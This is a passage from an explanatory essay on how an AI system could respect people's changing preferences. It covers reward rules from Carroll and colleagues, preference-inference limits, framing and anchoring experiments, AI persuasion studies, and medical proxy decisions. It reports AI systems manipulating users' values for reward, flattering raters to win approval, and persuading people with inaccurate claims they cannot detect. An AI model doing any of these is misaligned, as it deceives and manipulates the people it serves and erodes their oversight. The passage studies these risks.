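| Initial reward | The person as he is at the start | Locks in the views he starts with, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
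| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping him improve beyond that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, but the AI may not alter how he would have changed without it | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The current self, one step at a time | Serves clickbait, which pleases now and costs trust later |
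| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer | Needs a defence of that choice, and can still push the person away from the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | All selves, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob |

Some of these rules resemble current practice. Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time rule to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. They compare the final-reward rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, because a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater. The match is loose, and they say it depends on simplifications.

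Changing how far ahead the AI looks helps in some cases and hurts in others. An AI that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, because two steps of inaction earn 20 while showing him conspiracy theories twice earns −100 + 100 = 0. But looking only a short way ahead makes clickbait attractive. For a simple class of cases with two selves, Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI that uses the real-time rule and looks far enough ahead will always influence the person if the influenced self can have a higher average reward than the original self ever can.

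ParetoUD ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability) is their own proposal, and the most cautious. It resembles the approach of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who rank one option above another only when people never choose the second while the first is available. For Bob, it rules out even one conspiracy theory at the last of the three steps, because the original Bob would then score the plan at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 instead of 30. ParetoUD depends on a neutral way to do nothing, which Carroll and colleagues accept can be hard to define. At the reservoir, doing nothing means leaving the gates shut, which is the same as holding the water. When the spillway is sound, the manager who has lived with the farmers would score any release as worse than holding the water, so the rule would require the AI to keep the gates shut. If the gates were open by default, the same rule would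 favour the wetland.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and propose controlling how values change. They argue that an AI should ensure that a person's values develop coherently, with good information, without manipulation and in a way she endorses on reflection. They also divide preferences into four layers (passing wants, practical goals, personal commitments and abstract values), whereas a single θ combines them. This would let a designer treat the manager's wish to go home early differently from her concern for the farms. But the requirement that she endorse the change brings back an earlier difficulty, since the calm manager and the loyal manager each endorse their own way of deciding.

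### Changed values or mistakes?

One objection is that Bob's values never changed. Perhaps he always wanted the truth, and the conspiracy theories only gave him false beliefs about where to find it. There would then be one true reward function behind both of his scores, and the AI could try to recover it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would require either correcting for every flaw in his feedback or putting him in a condition where his feedback had none. They think the second is infeasible. A theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, is an obstacle to the first.

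Suppose we know a person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation. We want to explain it by a pair (p, R), where R is her values and p is her planner, the process, errors included, that turns values into behaviour. The pair fits if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any values, some planner makes the pair fit, because one possible planner produces π no matter what values it receives.

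Choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the person's behavior. One is that she always does what she least wants. Another is that she perfectly pursues the goal of doing exactly what she does. The third is that she wants nothing and just behaves that way.

The manager's form gives a less extreme example. Suppose she holds the water when the form lists the barley first and releases it when the form lists the birds first. Two explanations fit:

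| What she values more | The error she makes |
|---|---|
| The farms | Listing the birds first sways her towards releasing |
| The wetland | Listing the barley first sways her towards holding |

Both explanations would predict every decision she made, even if the AI watched her fill in the form for a thousand springs. More data would rule out explanations that make different predictions, such as that she ignores the order, but it can't separate two that always make the same predictions. Even if the AI knew all of D(i, r, z), her decision for every combination of information, route and idealization, it would know how she behaves but not which decisions reveal her values. Asking her doesn't automatically help, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says that she released the water only because the birds came first, the AI still needs a reason to believe that she is right about herself.

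The overseer may still have real values, but the designer has to add assumptions about her errors to find them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because observing her behaviour can't establish them.

One common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which treats the overseer's errors as random. This fixes how her values lead to her choices, so more data can narrow down the values, but the inferred values are wrong if her errors aren't random. Carroll and colleagues mention that an AI that assumes chess players know what they are doing may conclude that a weak player is trying to lose.

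Another is that her errors carry over from tasks where we know her goal. Suppose that when the manager is looking for the cheapest supplier, she is 20 percentage points more likely to pick an option if it is listed first and 20 points less likely if it is listed second. If she holds the water 80% of the time when the barley comes first and 40% when the birds come first, removing the effect gives 60% in both cases (again, the numbers are invented). This estimate is usable only if the order of the list has the same effect on both tasks and counts as an error in both.

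A designer could also assume that the manager is reliable in certain conditions, for example after a night's sleep with both options side by side. The AI would treat her choices in those conditions as her values and any departures as errors. Her choices in almost any reasonable set of conditions will show that she doesn't want the valley flooded. But when the spillway is sound, the designer has to decide whether the conditions include a month with the farming families or a month at the wetland, and the AI will treat the effect of the other month as a mistake.

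## Controlled experiments on information, order and framing

A mathematical model can describe a manager who holds the water after one briefing and releases it after another, but it can't show whether real people behave like that. To find out, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group the same facts in a different order or wording, and compare what the groups choose. They compare groups because a person who has read about the barley first can't go back and read about the birds first.

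Suppose 70% of one group would hold the water and 50% of the other would. Sampling error aside, the decision must then depend on the route for at least 20% of people. The true share may be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out in the group totals.

No experiment can give people everything relevant to a decision, so none can show directly that D(F, r, z) changes with r. But experiments can test whether the effect of order or wording shrinks among people who know more, reflect for longer or see both versions, as it should if the effect is a mistake that full information would remove.

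### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Philosophers who rely on judgments about imaginary cases have sometimes argued that order effects among ordinary people prove little about experts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. Order affected all three groups by similar amounts.

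*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports a follow-up attempt to eliminate the effect. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar heading for five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In another, Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

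Order made little difference to Push, which got an average rating of 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People judged Switch more harshly after considering a more troubling way of killing one person to save five, and its average rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of those who saw Switch first rated the two cases the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. Among participants who saw a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, the figures were 46% and 70%.

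The same people chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, and program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options listed deaths and 32% when they listed people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. At least 47% of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently under the other wording.

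Neither expertise nor reflection made the effects detectably smaller. The study was large enough to detect even a small difference between philosophers and other participants, and it found none. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two boxcar cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. This shift was bigger than among the other philosophers, but the difference may be due to chance. Half of all participants were told to think about other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 for the other half.

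Reflection did change some verdicts. Of those who had to reflect, 39% rated the two boxcar cases the same, against 54% of the others. But this shift occurred in both orders, and the gap between the orders stayed about as wide. Likewise, a designer who asked for the manager's reflective decision might get a different answer from her hasty one, but that answer might still depend on the order in which things were presented to her.

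Still, 98 seconds is very little time for reflection, and the manager could have a week. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit they are still inclined to think that a sufficiently expert person would resist these effects. General principles may also be steadier than verdicts on cases. One such principle, the doctrine of double effect, holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of the philosophers tested endorsed it when the cases came in one order, and 46% when they came in the other. In the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the earlier result didn't replicate.

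The two wordings may also not have given people the same information. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". If so, the first wording makes the safe program sound better, and people who switch are making no error. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have the same effect in the second disaster that each person considered. Instead, choices there moved closer to an even split, as though people were partly carrying over their first answer.

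### Two ways of describing cancer treatment

A similar objection is much stronger against a famous medical experiment. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. For radiation, the figures are 0, 23 and 78. Surgery is therefore more dangerous at first, but more of its patients are alive after five years.

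Overall, 58% of participants chose surgery when they saw how many people would die, and 75% chose it when they saw how many would live. Patients, students and physicians all showed the effect, so medical training didn't remove it. Surgery was also more popular when the researchers named the treatments than when they left them unidentified. That result is harder to interpret, since people who saw the name may have drawn on what they already knew about surgery.

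Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that people were misreading the death figures. The 32 people who died within a year include the 10 who died during surgery. Anyone who misses this and adds the figures will get 108 deaths from surgery (10 + 32 + 66) and 101 from radiation (0 + 23 + 78), so radiation will seem better over five years as well. The survival figures don't lead to this mistake, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

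Macchi and Zulato first repeated the original experiment with 150 Italian students. They then gave another 180 students either the original wording or a new one, which says that 10 people die during surgery, 22 more by the end of the first year and 34 more by the end of the fifth. These are the shares who chose surgery:

| Experiment | Wording | Told how many survive | Told how many die |
|---|---|---|---|
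| McNeil and colleagues | original | 75% | 58% |
| Macchi and Zulato, first study | original | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second study | original | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second study | new | 73.3% | 71.1% |

In a third study, 430 people saw only death figures. With the original wording, 17.0% chose surgery and just over half said the numbers didn't add up. With the new wording, 68.5% chose surgery and 11.4% complained about the numbers. Among those who chose radiation after reading the original wording, 45.3% cited its long-term results, even though these are worse than surgery's.

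This is good evidence of a mistake that clearer information removes. If the reservoir manager reversed her decision because she had counted some failed fields twice, the AI could safely ignore the reversal. However, Macchi and Zulato call their explanation only one possible interpretation, and their participants were mostly students or online volunteers. Double counting may also explain less of the smaller effect that McNeil and colleagues found, which appeared among physicians too.

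Another remedy is to give people both sets of figures. *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians* (Mazur and Hickam, 1990) tested this with the same cancer data, without naming the disease or the treatments. Patients who saw survival and mortality figures side by side chose as patients who saw only mortality figures would be expected to. The mortality figures seem to have outweighed the survival figures, so showing both didn't produce a neutral midpoint.

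I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a more encouraging study. People made the most accurate decisions when they saw mortality, survival and the relative reduction in mortality together. Treatments looked most beneficial when people saw the relative reduction and least beneficial when they saw survival rates. A treatment that cuts deaths from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100, for example, halves mortality but raises survival only from 96% to 98%. Doctors were as prone to framing as patients. Both studies could be right, because a fuller presentation can correct someone's estimate of what a treatment achieves and still influence how much she dreads an early death.

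### Values that people make up on the spot

Macchi and Zulato could detect the mistake because the deaths have a correct total. When the manager says how many hectares of barley a breeding season is worth, there is no correct figure to check the answer against, and people asked for such values may base them on almost anything.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The students with the highest fifth of numbers offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while those with the lowest fifth offered $16.09. But more than 95% of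 students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Most of them apparently knew which of the two they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

In another experiment, participants had unusually full information about what they were pricing. The researchers played an unpleasant 30-second sound to 132 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of various lengths. The average was 39.82 cents in the 10-cent group and 59.60 cents in the 50-cent group. Everyone had already heard the sound, so ignorance of what it was like can't explain the difference.

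Ariely and colleagues argue that a person's first answer, however arbitrary, sets a precedent for later ones. Someone who agrees to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle of wine will then pay more than $25 for a rare one. The manager's answers about larger and smaller colonies of birds could be consistent in the same way, even if they all depended on a number she happened to see on the first day.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes researchers who repeated the procedure in a laboratory instead of a classroom. They found very weak effects on what people would pay or accept, and none when people were pricing lotteries. The blog Data Colada defends the original result, noting that in another replication the starting figure and the length of the sound both had smaller effects in cents, so the relative effect of the starting figure was about the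 same. One of the bloggers repeats the social security experiment with his students every year and reports success. So arbitrary numbers probably influence prices, but a threefold difference is unlikely to be typical.

People may also accept a value as their own because they think they have already expressed it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 volunteers a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. After the volunteers had rated the statements, a hidden sticky patch reversed the meaning of two of them. For example, someone who had agreed that an action may be permissible even if it harms innocent people now seemed to have agreed that such an action is not permissible. When the researchers asked the volunteers to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals. Many argued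 coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Some of this may be ordinary trust. It is reasonable to believe a form in one's own handwriting, and some people may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time. But Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that similar false feedback still affected political attitudes a week later. The change was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the position they wrongly thought they held. If the AI mistakenly tells the manager that she favoured the wetland last spring and asks her why, she may give good reasons, and by giving them she may come to favour it. Her explanation would then be poor evidence that she favoured it before the AI asked.

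### Facts, policies and moral arguments

Learning new facts may change people's beliefs without changing their decisions. For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva ran online experiments with about 4,000 Americans. Participants who received interactive information about income inequality and taxes became much more likely to see inequality as a serious problem, but their views on most taxes and benefits barely moved. The exception was the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances. Support for it roughly doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

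As in the spillway example, one fact about the estate tax changed what many people wanted. Kuziemko and colleagues partly attribute the small changes on other policies to low trust in government, so those results don't necessarily reflect fixed values. A person can be alarmed by inequality and still oppose a new benefit because she expects officials to waste the money. That expectation is also a factual belief, which the information about inequality didn't address. A small response to a few facts therefore doesn't establish that full information would have a small effect.

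Moral arguments can change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel and the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a later study by the same researchers, the share fell from 51% to 42% after similar teaching and did not fall in a comparison group.

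It is unclear whether these students' values changed. Some may have always cared about animal suffering and only then learned how farms cause it. Others may have come to care about farm animals for the first time, or copied classmates who spoke well. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference.

### When an AI supplies the information

Most of these experiments used text that a researcher wrote in advance, but an AI can choose each sentence in response to what the person has just said. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much influence this gives an AI over opinions on ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether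 the persuader was a person or an AI.

On average, AI persuaders moved opinion 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Members of the public moved it 4.7 points more, and elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, moved it 8.3 points more. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

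The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But the limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so this comparison can't show how much an AI could achieve by rearranging the same facts. Hossain and colleagues came closer to testing this by grouping the steps in an agent's log under a summary, but the difference they found may have been due to chance.

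A designer would want an AI to defer to people's new opinions if they had changed their minds because they learned true things, but the evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones, and just as closely with the feeling of having learned a lot. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had made things up. An overseer's impression that an AI has briefed her well would therefore be weak evidence that the briefing was accurate.

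The AIs' advantage over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These AIs were instructed to win people over to one side, which a designer could forbid. The results therefore show how far an AI can move people when it tries to, and an AI told to give the manager balanced information might move her much less.

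In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. People may have forgotten the claims, or they may have remembered them but no longer found them convincing. If the manager changed in the same way, her answer on the evening of a briefing would often differ from her answer the following spring. By then the AI would influence her less, but she might also remember less of what it told her.

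## Evidence from medicine and public deliberation

The people in these experiments could answer for themselves. When a patient is unconscious, however, the doctor has to work out what the patient would choose. Political scientists have also tried to estimate how people would vote if they knew more about politics. An AI would face much the same problem with an absent or badly informed overseer.

### Deciding as the patient would

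When a patient can't decide about her own treatment, a relative or someone she has named usually decides for her. Substituted judgment is the rule that this proxy should make the decision the patient would have made. If a patient in a coma needs dialysis, for example, her daughter should accept it if her mother would have, even if the daughter herself would refuse it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits the rule into a question about what the patient would have decided if she had been able to, and a moral claim that the proxy should decide the same way. The question has the same form as the AI's question about the manager, except that the hypothetical condition is being able to decide rather than being fully informed.

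Nobody can check a proxy's answer in a real case, because there is no way to find out what treatment an incapacitated patient wants (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007). Researchers instead ask patients who can still make decisions what treatment they would want if they couldn't, and separately ask their proxies to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma for months, breathing with a machine, and says whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

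The same three researchers reviewed 16 studies of this kind in 2006. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and the proxies were right about 68% of the time. Proxies whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that physicians did worse.

It is less clear whether talking with the patient helps. The 2006 review found that proxies who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate, and according to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations may only make proxies less likely to say that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes one study in which earlier discussion was associated with much higher accuracy, and another in which proxies did better after listening to the patient talk about her values. Across the studies it covers, proxies' accuracy ranges from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

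These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much patients agree with one another. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Their proxies predicted 96% of the choices. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The kappa statistic, which accounts for this, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, given how often each side says yes. Kappa was 0.18 for this scenario and slightly below zero for another.

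Shalowitz and colleagues used survey results to build a rule that similarly predicts a patient's choice without information about her own values. It predicts that she wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%, though they suspect that these scenarios were easier than average. An AI could get a similar score at the reservoir by predicting that the manager, like nearly everyone, would not flood the valley, but we would learn little from that score about how she weighs barley against birds.

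Some of the proxies' errors may come from their own preferences. The older people in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely put their own aside. An AI has no end-of-life wishes of its own, though it may have picked up other people's from its training data.

### Patients who change their minds

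All of these scores use what the patient said on one day as the right answer. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies, with 5,711 patients in total, that asked seriously ill patients about their preferences more than once. The studies covered choices about life-sustaining treatment and place of death, and broader goals such as living longer or avoiding pain. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at least once.

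Earlier reviews had found that preferences were stable, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies in the new review, the share of patients who changed their preferences was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic. However, more rounds would produce more changes in answers even if every patient had a settled view and sometimes misreported it. Suppose each patient has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of her settled answer each time she is asked. Then 18% of patients will change their answer at least once if researchers ask twice, and 52% will if researchers ask seven times, the most in any of the studies.

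With the same invented patients, a proxy who knew every patient's settled view would still match only 90% of their answers, because the answers are noisy. A proxy who matched 68% would be right about the settled view 72.5% of the time, since 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.1 = 0.68. Noise of this size would therefore explain only a small part of the proxies' errors.

But the calculation assumes that each patient has a settled view. If in March a patient wants to live as long as possible and in June she wants only comfort, a proxy can be right about March and wrong about June, so the proxy's accuracy is undefined until someone picks a date. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier. That is good advice while the patient can still speak, but once she can't, her proxy has to go by something she said earlier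 or guess what she would say now.

The reasons patients change their preferences also matter. In three of the studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, and in one of these they moved towards more aggressive treatment. Correcting such a misunderstanding is like telling the manager about the spillway. Other changes were associated with hopelessness, depression or a recent stay in hospital. A designer who excluded these changes would have to assume that low mood distorts a patient's judgment, just as a designer who wants the manager's calm decision assumes that distress distorts her judgment. A stay in hospital might also teach a patient what treatment is like.

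The patients' health, mood and knowledge all changed between interviews, so the studies can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The studies also don't show that a patient with full information in March would still have disagreed with herself in June.

### Choices that are informed and fit the patient's values

Many patients are capable of deciding but don't know enough to decide well. Doctors can give them a decision aid, which is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients work out what matters most to them. A Cochrane review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions.

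People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge. The review measures success by whether a person makes a choice that is informed and fits her values, which is closer to the question about overseers. Twenty-one trials reported this measure. In its summary, *Evidence Profile Q1*, the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario reports that 2,199 of 4,860 people with an aid made such a choice (45%), compared with 1,247 of 4,517 without one (28%). After weighting the trials, Stacey and colleagues estimate that people with an aid are 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in this result because so few of the trials measured it. The trials also differed widely in how much the aids helped.

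A panel of experts might settle whether a scan shows a tumour, but not whether a particular woman should have the scan, so researchers can't check choices like hers against a correct answer. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), they most often measured informed choice by combining knowledge, attitude and action. For example, in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, Reder and Kolip (2017) randomly gave 50-year-old German women either the standard brochure about breast screening or the brochure and an online aid. The study counted a woman's choice as informed if she answered at least four of seven factual questions correctly and acted on her attitude to screening, by attending if it was positive or staying away if it was negative.

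Reder and Kolip measured attitude on a scale from −8 to +8 and counted zero as positive. A well-informed woman who scored zero, and so leaned neither way, was therefore counted as making an informed choice if she attended but not if she stayed away. Reder and Kolip acknowledge that the results depend on such cut-offs, and counting zero as negative would have reversed the two classifications. The measure has no category for an informed woman without a preference.

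The aid also changed the attitudes against which the researchers judged women's choices. Three months later, women who had received only the brochure had a more positive attitude to screening than those who had used the aid. Suppose a woman would have favoured screening and attended after reading the brochure, but would have opposed it and stayed away after using the aid. If she knew enough in both cases, both choices would count as informed and consistent with her values. She may have wanted all along to avoid both cancer and needless treatment, and learned from the aid how much screening changes the chance of each. But the measure would give the same result if the aid had changed what she cared about.

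The review *Clarifying Values* raises a related concern about exercises that help patients work out what matters to them. These exercises increase the match between patients' values and choices, and the most promising ones calculate how well each option fits the values a patient has entered. The review suggests that they may work because they show patients this fit. A patient who chooses the highest-scoring option will match her stated values almost automatically. But if the exercise lists the values in advance, she may be unable to add one that matters to her.

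Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret between people who used a decision aid and people who didn't. We might expect less regret if aids help people make choices that suit them better, but even people without an aid reported little, about 16 on a scale from 0 to 100, so there wasn't much room for improvement.

Researchers don't agree on what to measure, either. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* compares 16 earlier reviews and finds that no two define the same concept in the same way. Most of the studies in those reviews measured what patients knew, and far fewer checked whether the choice matched the patient's values. In one review of 86 studies, 60 measured knowledge and 13 checked whether choices matched values.

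A trial comparing a decision aid with a brochure can therefore show that the aid helps more people both learn enough and make a choice that matches their stated attitude. To learn whether there is a single informed choice, researchers would have to compare two aids that were equally accurate and complete but presented the information differently. The experiments on cancer statistics suggest that people might not always choose the same treatment with both aids.

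### Patients who have lived with the condition

A patient might know every statistic about a condition and still not know what living with it is like. If first-hand experience filled that gap, people with that experience should value the condition similarly. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Misremembering colostomies?* by surveying 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that brings the bowel out through the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons had since reversed the operation for 100 of them. The researchers also surveyed 567 members of the public.

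Researchers used a method called time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. Someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight years in good health gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did, and about the same value as the public. An AI trying to find out what an "experienced" person would choose could therefore get different answers from current and former patients, although both groups have lived with a colostomy.

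Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients misremember. These patients may infer that a colostomy must have made life miserable, rather than recall how they felt. If so, current patients are better informed, and the disagreement comes from a mistake that good records could correct.

Another explanation is that former patients remember correctly. Their colostomies were all reversible, and people may adapt more easily to a condition they know is permanent. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Happily hopeless* by following 107 people for six months after this kind of bowel surgery. They summarize the result in their subtitle as adaptation to a permanent disability but not to a temporary one. If so, the two groups in the earlier study had different experiences, and each may be right about its own.

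The groups may also use the scale differently. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues found in *It must be awful for them* that people's own health affects how they rate other conditions, which could produce a gap even if everyone agreed about what a colostomy is like. This is a more serious worry for simple quality-of-life ratings than for time trade-off, where people say how many years of life they would give up.

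The most troubling possibility for a designer is that adaptation changes people's values. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* notes that many patients come to rate life with a disability or disease more highly after several years. They may have discovered that it was never as bad as they feared, or stopped caring about the things it took away, such as swimming. A healthy woman deciding whether to accept a permanent colostomy would want to know which. The judgment of colostomy patients would be useful to her if they had learned that they could still enjoy most of life, but she might reasonably refuse to be guided by them if they had lost interest in what she loves.

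The study can't separate these explanations, because it compared different people at one time and colostomy reversal was not randomly assigned. It does show that "ask someone who has been through it" is an incomplete instruction. In the reservoir example, a designer would likewise have to specify whether the AI should consult the manager during her month at the wetland or a year after she came home.

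### Predicting the patient with AI

If relatives wrongly guess a patient's treatment preferences about a third of the time, an algorithm might do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal, a Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment choices, and using the answers to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. For example, if 90% of people similar to a patient would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in the last stage of dementia, the patient probably would too.

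Critics objected that a patient's care should depend on her own values and not on what people of her age and religion tend to want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version known as the P4, a language model that developers would train further on one person's data, such as her social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, also by the P4's proposers, compares the model to a "digital psychological twin".

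The P4 has met objections too. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues for the claim in its title and proposes a different AI tool. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recommends using digital tools to help people make choices rather than to infer what they would choose. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* collects reasons on both sides. The P4's proposers grant that some objections have weight but deny that they are reasons not to develop it.

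In that reply, the proposers still describe the P4 as something to be built, so its accuracy is an open question. The obvious test is the one researchers have used on relatives, and the P4 would have to be more accurate than both the relatives and a simple rule based on what most people want.

Even a P4 that passed testing would have learned from what the patient wrote while healthy. It might predict perfectly that she would refuse a colostomy today, yet fail to predict what she would say after living with one for a year. It would also produce an answer for a patient who had never formed a view. A designer could try to detect such cases by giving the simulated patient the same facts in several orders and checking whether its answer changed. This would require evidence that the real patient would react to the order in the same way.

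### Estimating what an informed public would think

Political scientists have worked on a similar problem for whole populations. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from six American presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992, to estimate how people would have voted with full information. The interviewers had rated how much each person knew about politics. Bartels fitted a statistical model in which the effect of someone's characteristics, such as age, income and religion, could depend on this rating. A simplified version with one characteristic is

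support = a + bK + cX + d(K × X),

where K is knowledge, from 0 to 1, and X is 1 for people who have the characteristic and 0 for everyone else. The last term lets knowledge affect the two groups differently. To simulate an informed public, the researcher leaves everyone's X as it is, sets everyone's K to 1 and adds up the predictions.

Suppose half the people in the manager's valley are farmers, and three quarters of each group know little about the reservoir. These (invented) shares want to hold the water:

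| Group | Know little | Know a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 80% | 60% |
| Townspeople | 50% | 30% |

A poll would find that 60% of the valley's residents want to hold the water. If everyone thought like the well-informed members of their own group, only 45% would want to.

Bartels estimated that full information would change the probability of an individual's vote by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these changes cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus used a similar method on policy questions, measuring knowledge with factual quizzes. He also found that errors don't fully cancel out, partly because some social groups know more than others and so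 have more influence on poll results.

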